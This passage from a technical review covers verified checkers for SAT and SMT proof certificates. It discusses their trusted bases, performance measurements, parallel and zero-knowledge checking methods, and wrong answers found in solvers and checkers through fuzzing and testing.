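"Parses" here refers to a parsing function defined in HOL4. Tan and colleagues proved that printing any well-formed formula and parsing the result gives back a formula with the same meaning. This rules out a parser that ignores minus signs, but it covers only files formatted as the printer would format them. For lrat_isa, Lammich instead wrote a grammar that relates sequences of bytes to formulas, proved that no file can represent two different formulas, and verified the parser against the grammar. Lammich believed this was the first checker with a verified parser, although cake_lpr's parsing code already had a proof. The main advance is probably the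 grammar, an independent description of the file format that readers can compare with the standard without studying a parser.

### What remains trusted

All seven checkers below have a soundness theorem, but the theorems differ in how much they cover. Every checker also relies on the proof assistant, the operating system and the hardware being correct.

| Checker | Certificates | What the theorem covers | Also trusted |
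|---|---|---|---|
| ACL2 checker (2017) | LRAT | The Lisp function that ACL2 runs | ACL2's way of running optimized code; code that reads the formula |
| Coq checker (2017) | LRAT | A function in Coq | Translation to OCaml; OCaml's compiler; code that reads the formula |
| GRAT | DRAT, after conversion | An Isabelle function, with the formula as an array of integers | Isabelle's code generator; the Standard ML compiler; parser; command-line code |
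| cake_lpr | LRAT, LPR | x64 machine code, including the parser | HOL4's definition of parsing; the model of the machine |
| lrat_isa | LRAT with RUP steps only | LLVM code, including the parser | The grammar; translation from LLVM code to machine code |
| Lean's built-in checker | LRAT | A function in Lean | Lean's compiler and runtime, if the function runs as compiled code |
| CakePB | VeriPB's inequalities | Machine code, including the parser | As for cake_lpr |

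LLVM code is a low-level language that many compilers produce just before machine code. The ACL2 checker doesn't have to be translated into another language, because ACL2 can run its own functions directly. The checker uses fast built-in operations on data that can be changed in place, and Tan and colleagues point out that users must trust ACL2's implementation of these operations.

GRAT, an Isabelle checker also from 2017, relies on an unverified program to add the hints, just as LRAT checkers rely on DRAT-trim. Its format treats RAT steps differently from LRAT. Lammich explains in *GRAT* that a certificate lists at the start which literals matter for its RAT steps and how often. The checker keeps lists of candidate clauses for only those literals, so it avoids LRAT's scan of the whole formula.

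Some entries in the table are much less likely to cause harm than others, so counting them doesn't give a ranking. According to GRAT's web page, a fault in Isabelle's code generator would most likely produce a program that doesn't compile or that stops with an error. The fault would matter only if it turned a rejection into an acceptance. The page also reports that fewer than five bugs were found in Isabelle's kernel over a decade, and that none of them let a false theorem through unnoticed. Still, verifying the machine code removes the need for such arguments about the code generator and the compiler. According to CakeML's *Verified Proof Checking*, the parts that must still be trusted are the definitions of parsing and of the logic, the model of the machine and its match with the real one, and HOL4.

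CakePB has the same foundations. For problems about finding one graph inside another, its developers also verified the translation from graphs into inequalities. The output is then a statement about the graphs themselves, so the user doesn't have to trust the encoding.

Using two checkers built with different compilers also guards against a faulty compiler. As with SMT certificates, Philipp's AI agents wrote two LRAT checkers, one that Isabelle exports as Standard ML and one in Rust. A bug in either compiler could affect only one checker, so a false certificate would still have to pass the other.

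At first, the Rust checker's proof covered the check but not the code that reported the result to the user. Philipp found that a version with the two exit calls swapped still passed verification, although it printed "verified" for every certificate it rejected. In the corrected version, the program can call the accepting exit only where Verus can prove that the formula is unsatisfiable. The few lines that print the message remain trusted. cake_lpr never had this gap because its theorem covers the text on standard output.

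### Verdicts and theorems

The verdict that cake_lpr prints is the output of a program. HOL4 contains a theorem about what that output means, but no theorem that the particular formula is unsatisfiable. A mathematician who wants to use the result as a step in a longer formal proof needs a theorem of unsatisfiability that the kernel has accepted and later proofs can cite by name.

A proof assistant can replay each line of a SAT certificate inside its kernel, as it can with SMT certificates. The `lrat_proof` command in Lean's mathematical library does this, but the proof object it produces grows with the certificate. In Szeider's tests, the command ran out of memory on a 63 MB certificate.

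A more compact way is called reflection. Lean's built-in checker comes with a theorem that if the checker returns "true" for a formula and a certificate, the formula is unsatisfiable. To apply the theorem to a particular formula, Lean only has to establish that the checker returns "true" for that formula and its certificate. *Composing SAT and Algebraic Certificates in Lean for End-to-End Circuit Verification* (2026) describes two tactics for this. With `decide`, the kernel carries out the computation itself, which adds nothing to the trusted base but suits only small computations. With `native_decide`, Lean runs the checker as compiled code and records the outcome as an axiom.

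This native-evaluation axiom asserts that a particular expression evaluated to "true" when the compiled code ran. The kernel accepts it without repeating the computation. Lean can list the axioms behind a theorem, so the dependence is visible. A theorem that combines many certificates may list hundreds of thousands of these axioms. Szeider notes that they all rest on the same compiler and runtime, so adding more of them doesn't increase the amount of trusted code.

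An earlier project ran cake_lpr outside Lean and entered each verdict in Lean as an axiom. Neither this approach nor reflection clearly requires less trust. cake_lpr has the stronger correctness proof, which extends to its machine code, whereas nobody has verified Lean's compiler. But the axiom is whatever proposition the connecting code writes, and no proof shows that it matches the formula cake_lpr read. With reflection, the formula in the theorem is the one the checker received.

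### Turning a stream into a Lean theorem

Ordinary reflection loads the whole certificate into memory, and an interrupted check has to start again. Szeider's tool lrat-catcher avoids both problems by dividing the check into pieces, without changing Lean's built-in checker.

The earlier formula (x ∨ y) ∧ (x ∨ ¬y) ∧ (¬x ∨ y) ∧ (¬x ∨ ¬y), with its clauses numbered 1 to 4, shows how this works. Its LRAT certificate adds x as clause 5, deletes clauses 1 and 2, and then adds the empty clause. Suppose the tool splits the certificate before the last line and saves a snapshot of the checker's current clauses, which are 3, 4 and 5. The first piece starts from the original formula and must end in exactly this snapshot. If it does, a lemma establishes that if the snapshot is unsatisfiable, so is the original formula. The second piece derives the empty clause from the snapshot, which proves that the snapshot,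 and therefore the original formula, is unsatisfiable. A long certificate has many snapshots, and the implications form a chain from the last snapshot back to the first.

The snapshots don't need to be trusted. If someone removed clause 5 from the file, the first piece would no longer end in the saved snapshot, and its check would fail. The lemmas hold for any list of clauses, so even a wrong snapshot that passed every check couldn't produce a false theorem. lrat-catcher also rebuilds the checker's working data for unit propagation from the clauses instead of saving it, so a damaged file can't put the checker into an inconsistent state.

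The tool has two modes. In file mode, each piece of a stored certificate becomes a separate Lean file, and after an interruption Lean processes only the files it hasn't finished. In stream mode, Lean reads the certificate from a pipe block by block and does the forward checking described earlier, without stored files.

In stream mode, the stream comes from outside Lean and is gone afterwards, but a theorem has to be about fixed mathematical objects. Szeider therefore represents the stream as a function, called a feed, that gives the block of certificate lines for each block number. The soundness lemma is that if the checking loop returns "true" on any feed, the formula is unsatisfiable. A garbled or malicious stream can therefore make the check fail, but it can't lead to a false theorem. Lean accepts a recursive function only if it is sure to end, so the loop has a counter that decreases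 with each block. If the counter reaches zero before the check is finished, the check fails.

The native-evaluation axiom still has to name the feed that the run used, which lrat-catcher declares as a constant with no definition that Lean can inspect. If the feed were defined as, say, "always returns nothing" while its compiled code read the pipe, the axiom would state that the loop had succeeded on an empty certificate. Lean could prove this false, and a false axiom allows a proof of anything. Without a definition, the axiom has nothing to contradict, and it is true for at least one feed, the one that returns the blocks just read.

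Each import also needs its own constant. An earlier version of the tool used the same constant for every import, so the axioms from different certificates could not all be true together. Szeider does not claim any theorem from a large run made with that version.

In stream mode, the trusted base also includes 171 lines of Lean code that read bytes from the pipe. This code only has to leave the rest of the computation undisturbed, and it doesn't have to deliver the right bytes, since any bytes correspond to some feed.

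Other features of lrat-catcher help with very large problems. Deleted clauses leave gaps in the checker's list, so the tool can close the gaps at intervals to keep the list from growing with the certificate. A separate program then renumbers the clauses in the rest of the stream. This program need not be trusted, because a wrong number can only make the check fail. For cube-and-conquer, where the solver splits a formula into cases called cubes, lrat-catcher proves one theorem for each case. Another certificate shows that the cases cover every assignment by refuting the formula made of all the negated cubes. For the cubes x and ¬x, for example, that formula consists of the clauses ¬x and x, which contradict each other. A general lemma combines these results into a theorem about the original formula.

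Szeider also deliberately damaged files, for example by changing a digit in a snapshot, swapping two pieces or altering a hint. All ten faults stopped Lean before it produced a theorem, as did three faults in a stream. The lemmas already imply this outcome for the checker, so the tests mainly add evidence about the unverified code around it.

### What a soundness theorem leaves open

The soundness theorem does not guarantee that a checker accepts valid certificates, so even a program that rejects every certificate satisfies it. Developers have mostly chosen not to prove that their checkers accept valid certificates. Lammich considers such a proof less interesting because the solver may fail to produce a valid certificate anyway, and tested acceptance on a large set of benchmarks instead. Szeider deliberately omitted the proof.

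Philipp considered how someone could exploit this. A checker could reject valid certificates whenever the input contained a hidden trigger, or secretly copy its input elsewhere, and still satisfy the theorem. Only 14 worked examples and the benchmarks test whether Philipp's LRAT checkers accept valid certificates. A wrong rejection leaves the user without an answer but never gives a false one, so for most purposes it seems reasonable to leave acceptance to testing. Neither a soundness proof nor a proof of acceptance would rule out the secret copying.

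The theorem also relies on assumptions about the machine. GRAT's web page includes the hardware and the operating system in the trusted base of any software, and cake_lpr's theorem states its assumptions about the machine explicitly. If a memory error flips a bit during the check, the theorem no longer describes the program that is running. Repeating the check on another computer makes such an error much less likely to affect the conclusion.

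Finally, someone has to read the statement of the theorem. If the definition of "satisfiable" were mistakenly written so that no formula could meet it, every formula would count as unsatisfiable, and a checker that accepted everything would have a valid soundness proof. For GRAT, Lammich reduced this risk by proving the specification equivalent to a second one that uses only basic operations on lists. The second specification splits the array of integers into clauses at the zeros. It defines the formula as unsatisfiable if no assignment makes a literal true in every clause, where an assignment must give each integer and its negative opposite truth values. These definitions take a few lines of Isabelle, and a reader who accepts them doesn't need to read the proof or the checker's code.

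## What certificates cost to write and check

Writing a certificate slows the solver, and checking it takes time, memory and often disk space. Checking has usually been the more demanding of the two. By 2013, recording clause deletions in the certificate had made checking less demanding, but in 2023 Pollitt and colleagues wrote that checking a DRAT certificate often took several times as long as solving the problem.

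### From DRAT to LRAT

Pollitt and colleagues measured the total time needed to write and check certificates for 127 formulas that solvers had shown to be unsatisfiable at the 2022 SAT competition. CaDiCaL had up to 5,000 seconds per formula and wrote three kinds of certificate. The verified checker cake_lpr made the final check each time.

| CaDiCaL writes | Step before the final check | Average extra time over solving alone |
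|---|---|---|
| DRAT | DRAT-trim finds all the hints | 180% |
| FRAT | FRAT-rs fills in the missing hints | 125% |
| LRAT | lrat-trim removes unneeded lines | 30% |

At these rates, a formula that takes 1,000 seconds to solve takes 2,800 seconds in total with DRAT and 1,300 with LRAT. The 30% overhead includes writing, trimming and checking the certificate, so checking was now much faster than solving.

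Writing LRAT instead of DRAT slowed CaDiCaL by about 5% in a test by Pollitt and colleagues, who discarded the certificates so that disk speed wouldn't affect the result. The slowdown may be larger when certificates are saved to disk, because LRAT certificates take up much more space.

Results for individual problems can be far from the average. On one family of formulas from Amazon Web Services, CaDiCaL took less than 600 seconds and DRAT-trim about 6,000, while FRAT-rs didn't finish. When Pollitt and colleagues tried one of these formulas on a computer twice as fast, FRAT-rs took nearly 10 hours to turn a 400 MB certificate into a 3.8 GB one, and they couldn't explain why. The benefit of trimming also varies. Some certificates for sudoku formulas shrank to 1% of their size, but others kept more than 80% of their clauses.

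### What a stronger guarantee costs

Szeider ran several checkers on the same certificates, using a machine with 48 cores and 811 GB of memory. The table shows results for two certificates from Ramsey theory, a branch of combinatorics. lrat-check is a simple unverified checker. Szeider's own checker, lrat-catcher, ran in stream mode.

| Checker | Produces | CPU time, 276 MB | Memory, 276 MB | CPU time, 58.7 GB | Memory, 58.7 GB |
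|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| lrat-check | verdict | 2.8 s | 0.04 GB | 631 s | 0.6 GB |
| lrat_isa | verdict | 0.7 s | 0.03 GB | – | – |
| cake_lpr | verdict | 8.3 s | 8.9 GB | 2,560 s | 12.9 GB |
| lrat-catcher | Lean theorem | 13.1 s | 1.6 GB | 3,110 s | 4.9 GB |

lrat_isa read the smaller certificate in binary form. Given the same binary file, lrat-catcher took 10.8 seconds, about 15 times as long. So a Lean theorem costs about 15 times the CPU time of the fastest verified verdict, plus the 1.5 GB that Lean occupies before it reads anything. Compared with cake_lpr, the extra cost is much smaller, at about 20% on the 58.7 GB certificate. Most of these figures come from single runs.

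Most users care more about how checking time compares with solving time. Szeider also used lrat-catcher for five complete mathematical results. In four of them, importing the certificates into Lean took between a quarter and two thirds as much CPU time as solving. In the fifth, about a structure called a Keller graph, importing took 199 CPU-hours and solving took 51. The certificate for a symmetry-breaking step accounted for 180 of the 199 hours. That certificate uses RAT, and a likely reason for the long import is that each RAT line requires a slow scan of the whole formula.

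Philipp's measurements suggest that a verified checker can be as fast as an unverified one. On 65 certificates of between 10 MB and 4.6 GB, Philipp's verified Rust checker took about as long on one thread as the unverified lrat-trim, and with eight threads it took 38% as long. It can use several threads because each LRAT line lists all the clauses it relies on, so one thread can check a line, assuming the earlier clauses are valid, while other threads check those clauses. If the certificate has RAT steps, the checker goes back to a single thread.

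All of Philipp's timings come from one laptop that was running other work at the same time, and Philipp calls them indicative rather than controlled. Philipp's checker was about 12 times faster than lrat-check and about 8 times faster than cake_lpr, suggesting that lrat-check is slower than cake_lpr. Szeider, however, found lrat-check three times faster than cake_lpr on the 276 MB certificate. These results don't necessarily conflict, because Philipp ran cake_lpr only on the 29 certificates of up to 150 MB, and the ratio between two checkers' speeds may differ from one set of certificates to another.

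For SMT, Philipp compared the time Verus took to verify 20 Rust packages with the time needed to certify all 3,726 solver queries and check the last step of Verus's translation. The totals were almost equal, at 1,405 and 1,345 seconds, but one package accounts for most of both: Verus took 1,291 seconds on it and the checks took 743. On the package with the most queries, Verus took 75 seconds and the checks took 545.

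### Storage and memory

Streaming a certificate from the solver to the checker avoids storing it, but it saved no time when Szeider tried it with the 58.7 GB certificate. The solver alone took 294 minutes, and checking the stored file took 54. Connected by a pipe, the two took 347 minutes, almost exactly the sum. A pipe holds only a little data, so the solver had to wait for Lean whenever the pipe was full.

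When Szeider repeated a computation about empty hexagons among points in the plane, the solvers produced 174 TB of certificates for 312,418 cases without writing any of them to disk. Szeider estimates that checking took about 21% as much CPU time as solving. Without stored certificates, anyone who wants to check the result again must also solve the problem again.

A checker can still run out of memory during a long stream. Lean's checker keeps clauses in a list indexed by clause number, and deleted clauses leave gaps. On a 491 GB certificate, at most 0.2% of the added clauses were in use at any time, but memory grew to 23.0 GB. Closing the gaps at intervals cut this to 3.67 GB but increased CPU time by 45%.

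Closing the gaps more often saves little memory. On the 58.7 GB certificate, memory peaked at about 2.2 GB whether lrat-catcher closed the gaps 41 times or 2,668 times, but CPU time rose from 3,000 to 11,300 seconds. Shorter certificates don't accumulate enough gaps to make closing them worthwhile. For a 16.8 GB certificate, memory fell only from 2.34 to 1.80 GB, while the running time rose from 12 minutes to 23.

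### Parallel solvers

The two main ways to spread SAT solving over many processors are cube-and-conquer and clause sharing. Cube-and-conquer splits a problem into cases, each with its own certificate. In clause sharing, every thread works on the whole formula but searches differently, and the threads send each other useful learned clauses. *A Natively Parallel Proof Framework for Clause-Sharing SAT Solving* (Götz, Dörr and Schreiber, 2026) says that clause sharing usually performs better on varied collections of problems. Schreiber (2024) reports an average speedup of 419 on 3,072 cores for difficult problems in the slides *Trusted Scalable SAT w/ on-the-fly LRAT*.

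Sharing clauses between threads makes certificates harder to produce. Thread A may derive the empty clause using a clause from thread B, which B derived using a clause from thread C. None of the three logs then contains a complete refutation. A thread may also delete a clause that another thread still uses. Schreiber adds that parallel solvers are harder to trust because they involve more software and take more resources to test.

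In early attempts, all threads coordinated to write a single certificate, which was usually far too slow to check. One improvement for threads on the same machine is to keep a single copy of each shared clause in memory. *Scalable Proof Producing Multi-Threaded SAT Solving with Gimsatul* (2022) describes a solver that does this to save memory, which also makes its certificates smaller.

#### Merging the logs

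Götz and colleagues describe a 2023 method in which each thread writes its own LRAT-style log and the logs are merged afterwards. No two threads assign the same clause number, and a clause keeps its number when it is shared with another thread. Once a thread derives the empty clause, the threads read their logs backward and collect only the steps used in that derivation. If a step uses a clause from another thread, the other thread looks it up in its own log. The collected steps form one ordinary certificate.

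For problems solved on 1,520 cores, merging the certificates took about as long as solving on average, and checking the merged certificate took about twice as long. These are elapsed times, and a single processor did the checking. More cores also produce more certificate data. Some checks ran out of time, and one ran out of memory because a merged certificate can have more clauses in use at once than one machine can hold.

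#### Checking during the search

Schreiber's 2024 approach avoids the merged file by giving every solver thread its own checker process. The thread sends each learned clause and its hints to the checker. If the clause passes, the checker returns a fingerprint, a short code that only the checkers can compute. The thread includes the fingerprint whenever it shares the clause. Before another thread uses the clause, that thread's checker recomputes the fingerprint to confirm that some checker has accepted the clause.

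Götz and colleagues reported an overhead of at most a tenth of the overhead of merging. *Real-time Proof Checking for Distributed Incremental SAT Solving* (Schreiber, Fleury and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to users who repeatedly change a formula and solve it again. But the method leaves no certificate for a third party to check later, and its guarantee depends on the fingerprints as well as the checkers' logic.

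Tan, Schreiber and two colleagues have since built ImpCake, a formally verified real-time checker. SAtRes' *FMCAD'26* (2026), an announcement from Schreiber's research group, gives ImpCake's overhead as under 20% compared with unverified real-time checking, so its overhead compared with no checking is higher. The work includes a soundness theorem for an abstract model of clause sharing.

The choice of solver can also affect the overhead. SAtRes entered its parallel solver Mallob in the 2026 SAT competition with and without real-time checking. *Our FLoC 2026* (2026) reports that the checked version did significantly worse overall. That version also used CaDiCaL instead of Kissat, so the result doesn't show how much of the drop in performance came from checking.

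#### Keeping the certificate in pieces

PalRUP, a format by Götz and colleagues, has one file per thread, and all the files are checked in parallel. Each file is an LRAT-style certificate, restricted to RUP, with an extra kind of line for importing a clause from another thread.

The four-clause formula from earlier shows how this works:

(1) x ∨ y  (2) x ∨ ¬y  (3) ¬x ∨ y  (4) ¬x ∨ ¬y

Suppose there are two threads, one using even numbers for its new clauses and the other odd numbers. The even thread derives x as clause 6 from clauses 1 and 2. The odd thread imports clause 6 and derives the empty clause as clause 7, with hints 6, 3 and 4. Checking has three stages:

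1. Each checker goes through its own file and accepts imported clauses provisionally. The odd checker accepts clause 7 on the assumption that clause 6 is valid.
2. Each checker sends its imported clauses to the checkers for the threads that should have derived them. The number 6 is even, so clause 6 goes to the even checker.
3. Each checker confirms that its own file derives the clauses it has received, with the same numbers and literals.

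The formula is unsatisfiable if every checker finishes without an error and at least one file derives the empty clause.

Without a further rule, two threads could justify a false clause by importing it from each other. PalRUP prevents this by requiring every hint to have a smaller number than the clause it supports. For example, if clause 7 depends on clause 6, clause 6 can't depend on clause 7.

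Götz and colleagues tested PalRUP on up to 3,072 cores. Writing the certificate files added little to the solving time, and checking scaled much better than with merged certificates. Unlike real-time checking, PalRUP leaves files that someone else can check later. Its checker has no machine-checked proof of correctness yet, though Götz and colleagues designed it with one in mind.

### Checking by asking questions

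All of these methods must process at least the part of the certificate that the refutation uses. Even with perfect hints, this takes exponential time if the shortest certificate is exponentially long. An interactive protocol can avoid this work. The user's program, called the verifier, sends queries about the certificate to a program on the solver's side, called the prover. The verifier accepts only if the prover's responses are consistent, and the chance of error is very small.

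Czerner, Krauss and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-Prover Interactive Protocol for Certification of Resolution Refutations*, turn the certificate into polynomials. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, the clause (x ∨ y) becomes 1 − (1 − x)(1 − y), which is 0 only when both variables are 0. For clauses A and B to imply C, the product

A · B · (1 − C)

must be 0 for every choice of 0s and 1s.

For example, (x ∨ y) and (x ∨ ¬y) imply x. If the prover multiplies out the product for this step and replaces each x² with x and each y² with y, the result is 0. The replacement is valid because 0² = 0 and 1² = 1. If the step instead derived y from the two clauses, the result would be x(1 − y) instead of 0.

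To tell the two cases apart, the verifier chooses random whole numbers for x and y, not just 0 or 1, and calculates modulo the prime 2⁶¹ − 1. The first result is always 0, while the second is 0 only if x is 0 or y is 1, which has a chance of less than one in 10¹⁸.

The full protocol adds variables that encode the clause numbers, so that a few polynomials cover the entire certificate and a single random choice tests every step at once. The verifier would have to read the certificate to evaluate these polynomials, so it asks the prover for the value, then for the parts that make up that value, and so on until only three values from the encoded certificate remain. A second prover supplies those. The two provers must not communicate, because the second prover's answers have to come from polynomials that are fixed in advance, independently of the earlier questions. The verifier's running time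 is proportional to the size of the formula, plus a term that grows with the logarithm of the certificate's length.

Czerner and colleagues tested the protocol on 2,890 unsatisfiable formulas with at most 250 variables and 1,688 clauses. On the larger formulas, the verifier was about 1,000 times faster than tracecheck, an ordinary checker for resolution proofs. But the prover took about 150 times as long as the solver PicoSAT took to find the refutation, and sixteen formulas exceeded the one-hour limit. The slow prover also limited the tests to formulas that are small by current standards.

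The implementation omits the protocol's test that the second prover's answers come from polynomials of the right form, so the verifier currently assumes that they do. Even with the test, the verifier couldn't tell whether the two provers were secretly communicating. Czerner and colleagues therefore recommend such protocols for guarding against mistakes, but not against an attacker. They sketch how to extend their protocol from resolution to RUP, but it can't yet be extended to DRAT.

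### Checking without seeing the certificate

A company may want to prove that its design is safe without publishing the certificate, which could reveal details of the design or the company's solver. A zero-knowledge proof convinces the verifier that a refutation exists while revealing almost nothing else about it.

*Scaling Zero Knowledge UNSAT Verification via Normalized Chaining* (Karthikeyan, Kharitonov and colleagues, 2026) builds on an earlier protocol, ZKUNSAT. The prover first commits to every clause in the refutation, so the verifier can't see the clauses and the prover can't change them later. The protocol represents each clause as a polynomial whose roots stand for its literals. The two sides can then check a resolution step by checking equations between the polynomials without revealing them. The prover also looks up earlier clauses in a way that hides which ones it uses.

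ZKUNSAT needs a lot of memory because it breaks every learned clause into single resolution steps. If a clause takes five steps, the prover must also commit to the four intermediate clauses. Treating the five steps as one chain would avoid this, but the verifier would see the length of each chain and learn something about the refutation.

Karthikeyan and colleagues make all chains the same length. If that length is three, a chain of five steps becomes two chains of three, with one dummy step that resolves a clause with itself. The verifier learns only the number of chains, their common length and the size of the largest clause. The prover must choose the length without looking at the refutation, since a length chosen to fit the refutation would reveal information about it. For the same reason, the prover shouldn't run the protocol on the same refutation with different lengths.

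They tested this on 510 refutations of formulas from the 2002 SAT competition, with 32 GB of memory for each program and a limit of 25,000 seconds. ZKUNSAT certified 220 and ran out of memory on the other 290. Chains of length 16 raised the number certified to 357. With length 32, fewer runs exhausted the memory, but the dummy steps took so much time that 50 runs hit the time limit, and the number certified fell to 339.

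Karthikeyan and colleagues chose such old formulas because newer ones tend to have refutations too large for these protocols. Ordinary tools handle the same refutations easily. During test preparation, lrat-trim processed 548 of the 554 original certificates with 8 GB of memory.

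## Errors found in solvers and checkers

Certificates are worth producing only if solvers sometimes give wrong answers and checkers detect them. Researchers have tested both conditions by giving solvers unusual formulas and checkers false certificates.

### Fuzzing solvers

Robert Brummayer and Armin Biere presented a fuzzer for SMT solvers at the 2009 SMT meeting. In *New SMT debugging tools available*, a message to the field's mailing list, Barrett (2009) wrote that they had found "an impressive number of bugs" and that many developers had vowed to run the tools before every release.

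A year later, Brummayer, Lonsing and Biere (2010), in *Automated Testing and Debugging of SAT and QBF Solvers*, did the same for SAT solvers. Each of their three generators produced 10,000 formulas. The simplest generated random clauses of three literals. Another arranged the variables in layers and built clauses mostly from variables in nearby layers, and the last built random circuits and translated them into clauses. Most of the formulas had to be easy, because fuzzing depends on running many tests, but trivial ones would not have tested the solvers' more complicated code. If one solver answered "unsatisfiable" and another returned an assignment that satisfied the formula, the first was wrong. If every solver answered "unsatisfiable", they took the answer as correct.

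Tests of 13 solvers from the 2007 SAT competition found defects in six, five of which gave wrong answers about satisfiability. One of the five was PicoSAT, which had come second in the competition's industrial category. Only one of the test generators, the circuit generator, exposed its error. Another, the multi-threaded solver MiraXT, could answer "satisfiable" on one run and "unsatisfiable" on the next, depending on the timing of its threads. Of 16 solvers from the 2009 competition, three had defects. Two crashed and one returned assignments that didn't satisfy the formula, but none gave a wrong answer about satisfiability. That looks like progress, although each generator ran for only one to three hours.

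A formula that exposes a fault may have thousands of clauses, most of them irrelevant. Brummayer and colleagues also wrote delta debuggers, which remove parts of the formula and keep each reduction that still triggers the fault, leaving the developer with a much smaller example.

Later campaigns looked specifically for false "unsatisfiable" answers from SMT solvers, which Mansur, Christakis and colleagues (2020) call critical bugs. They point out that an earlier fuzzer generated formulas whose correct answers were unknown, so it could reveal a critical bug only when solvers disagreed. Their fuzzer, STORM, which alters existing formulas, found 29 previously unknown critical bugs in seven mature solvers. According to Philipp, another 2020 campaign, by Winterer, Zhang and Su, found dozens of soundness bugs, most of them in z3. These counts depend partly on how thoroughly the testers tested each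 solver, so they can't be used to rank the solvers by reliability.

Paxian and Biere (2026), in *MaxSAT Fuzzing and Delta Debugging*, tested 43 competition solvers for MaxSAT and found failures in almost all of them. A MaxSAT solver must satisfy all the hard clauses of a formula while minimizing the total weight of the soft clauses it leaves unsatisfied. An answer of "optimal" means that no better assignment exists, which is as hard to confirm by inspection as an answer of "unsatisfiable". In the main weighted category, nearly every solver from 2022 and 2023 reported some assignment as optimal when a better one existed.

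The organizers of the 2024 competition, who included Paxian, then required every entrant to pass a set of minimized failing formulas. The average number of distinct failures per solver in that category fell from 6.6 in 2023 to 3.0 in 2024, even though each solver was tested on more formulas. The requirement probably explains only part of the drop, since at least two teams had also run the fuzzer themselves.

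### Wrong answers from current solvers

Mature solvers still give wrong answers. In November 2026 Philipp reported that z3, Boolector, Bitwuzla and clasp had answered "unsatisfiable" for satisfiable problems. Comparing the solvers' answers with results from cvc5, exhaustive enumeration and verified checkers revealed the errors.

The error in z3 concerns finite sets and occurs with the default settings. The formula says that B is a subset of {0, 1, 2, 3}, that B contains 0, and that B ∪ B has four elements. The set {0, 1, 2, 3} satisfies all three conditions, but z3 answers "unsatisfiable". With a non-default option, z3 also wrongly reports that no whole number x from −4 to 4 gives a nonzero result when x is divided by 5 and the result is divided by 2, using integer division. In SMT-LIB, dividing −1 by 5 gives −1, and dividing −1 by 2 gives −1 again, so x = −1 is a solution.

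Boolector and Bitwuzla, which specialize in bit-vectors, mishandled local definitions. Suppose a formula has a variable a and contains the expression "let a be 5 and b be a, in b = 0". In SMT-LIB, both definitions take effect at once, so b stands for the original variable a, and a = 0 satisfies the formula. Boolector instead gave b the new value 5 and answered "unsatisfiable". Bitwuzla made the same mistake when the first definition contained another "let".

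This error happens before the search begins, so only a checker that reads the original input could expose it, as with Sundance's refutation of the wrong problem.

The solver clasp works on answer-set programs, which are sets of rules that determine when facts hold. In one small program, the rules require b and allow the solver to choose b and c freely if e is false or b is true. No rule can make e true, so the program has two solutions, {b} and {b, c}. But clasp reports that it has none, because a simplification wrongly drops an option that also appears in the rule's condition. The same error can produce a false optimum. The standard program that prepares input for clasp avoids the error by adding an extra fact in such cases, so the error affects only programs written by hand in clasp's internal format or generated with other tools.

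### Checkers that accepted false certificates

Philipp also found errors in three unverified checking tools. One of them is in DRAT-trim's reading of numbers. Take a formula with two one-literal clauses, written in the input file as

```
8 0
-010 0
```

The first clause makes variable 8 true and the second makes variable 10, written as 010, false, so the formula is satisfiable. But DRAT-trim reads a number with a leading zero as octal (base 8), as many programming languages do. In octal, 010 is 8, so DRAT-trim reads the second clause as the negation of the first and accepts a certificate of unsatisfiability that consists only of the empty clause.

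A verified LRAT checker that reads the number as −10 would reject the certificate that DRAT-trim derives from this mistake, but a user who relies on DRAT-trim's verdict alone would not catch the error. The error occurs only if the input contains a number with a leading zero, which solvers and encoders have little reason to write.

The error in lrat-check, the simple LRAT checker that comes with DRAT-trim, could more easily matter in practice. Consider

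(x₁ ∨ x₂) ∧ (¬x₁ ∨ x₂),

which is satisfiable with x₂ true, and the one-line certificate `3 0 0`. The line adds the empty clause as clause 3 and gives no hints. Without hints there is no conflict, so the line should fail, but lrat-check accepts it.

It also accepts an empty clause with hints that don't justify it. Philipp's tests produced 229 such cases. A solver can trigger this error without any unusual input by writing the empty clause without a valid reason, a mistake a checker should catch. The error had returned after an earlier fix, and someone had already reported it and proposed a correction.

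The third tool is lrat-trim, version 0.2.0. Philipp gave it the clauses (x₁ ∨ ¬x₁) and ¬x₁, which are satisfiable with x₁ false. The first clause is always true, so it can't force a literal, but lrat-trim accepts it as a hint that does and so accepts a refutation of the two clauses.

Paxian and Biere came across a case where CGSS, a MaxSAT solver that writes certificates for VeriPB, reported a false optimum and VeriPB accepted the certificate. Another solver found a better assignment. A valid certificate can't prove a false statement, so either VeriPB accepted an invalid step or the certificate proved something different from what CGSS reported.

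Philipp reported most of the November 2026 findings to the maintainers on the 18th of that month. Three days later:

- The clasp maintainers had fixed both errors reported to them.
- The z3 maintainers had closed all three reports, two of them with a fix.
- The lrat-trim maintainer had confirmed the error, which the development version no longer has.
- The DRAT-trim maintainers had not yet replied about the octal error.

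Bitwuzla 0.10.0 had already corrected the "let" error. Boolector's developers have stopped maintaining it, so its version will probably stay wrong.

### Deletions that checkers ignore

A checker can also depart from the definition of DRAT without accepting anything false. DRAT-trim and similar checkers skip some deletions, and Rebola-Pardo and Biere explain why. To save time, such a checker keeps a list of the literals that unit propagation forces from the current formula, and starts each RUP test from that list. Suppose one clause forced x, x then forced y, and the certificate now deletes the first clause. To carry out the deletion, the checker would have to find every literal that depended on x and work out which ones other clauses still force. When checking backward, it would also have to restore the old list later.

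The checkers avoid this work by not deleting a clause if, according to the list, one of its literals is true and any others are false. The rule covers one-literal clauses and longer clauses that may have forced their true literal.

Skipping a deletion can't make a checker accept a satisfiable formula as unsatisfiable. It has the same effect as removing that line from the certificate and checking the rest. If the remaining certificate is valid, the formula is unsatisfiable, even if the original certificate had an error.

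But the checker may reject a certificate that is valid by the original definition. Rebola-Pardo and Biere give an example with the eight clauses that contain x, y and z in every combination of signs. The certificate first derives x, then uses a new variable w:

1. Add (w ∨ ¬x).
2. Delete (w ∨ ¬x).
3. Add (¬w ∨ ¬x).

Under the definition, the clause in step 3 is a RAT clause because no remaining clause contains w. But x is on the checker's list, so the clause from step 1 forces w, and the checker does not delete that clause. The clause in step 3 is then tested against the one from step 1 and fails. Conversely, if a certificate deletes x and a later line depends on x, that line is invalid under the definition, but DRAT-trim accepts the line because it has kept x.

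Rebola-Pardo and Biere checked how often DRAT-trim skips deletions in certificates from the 2017 SAT competition. It skipped at least one deletion in 95.5% of 1,857 certificates that it accepted, and more than 1,000 deletions in 43.8%. The two versions of DRAT could disagree on any certificate with a skipped deletion, but measuring how often they actually disagree requires a checker that follows the definition.

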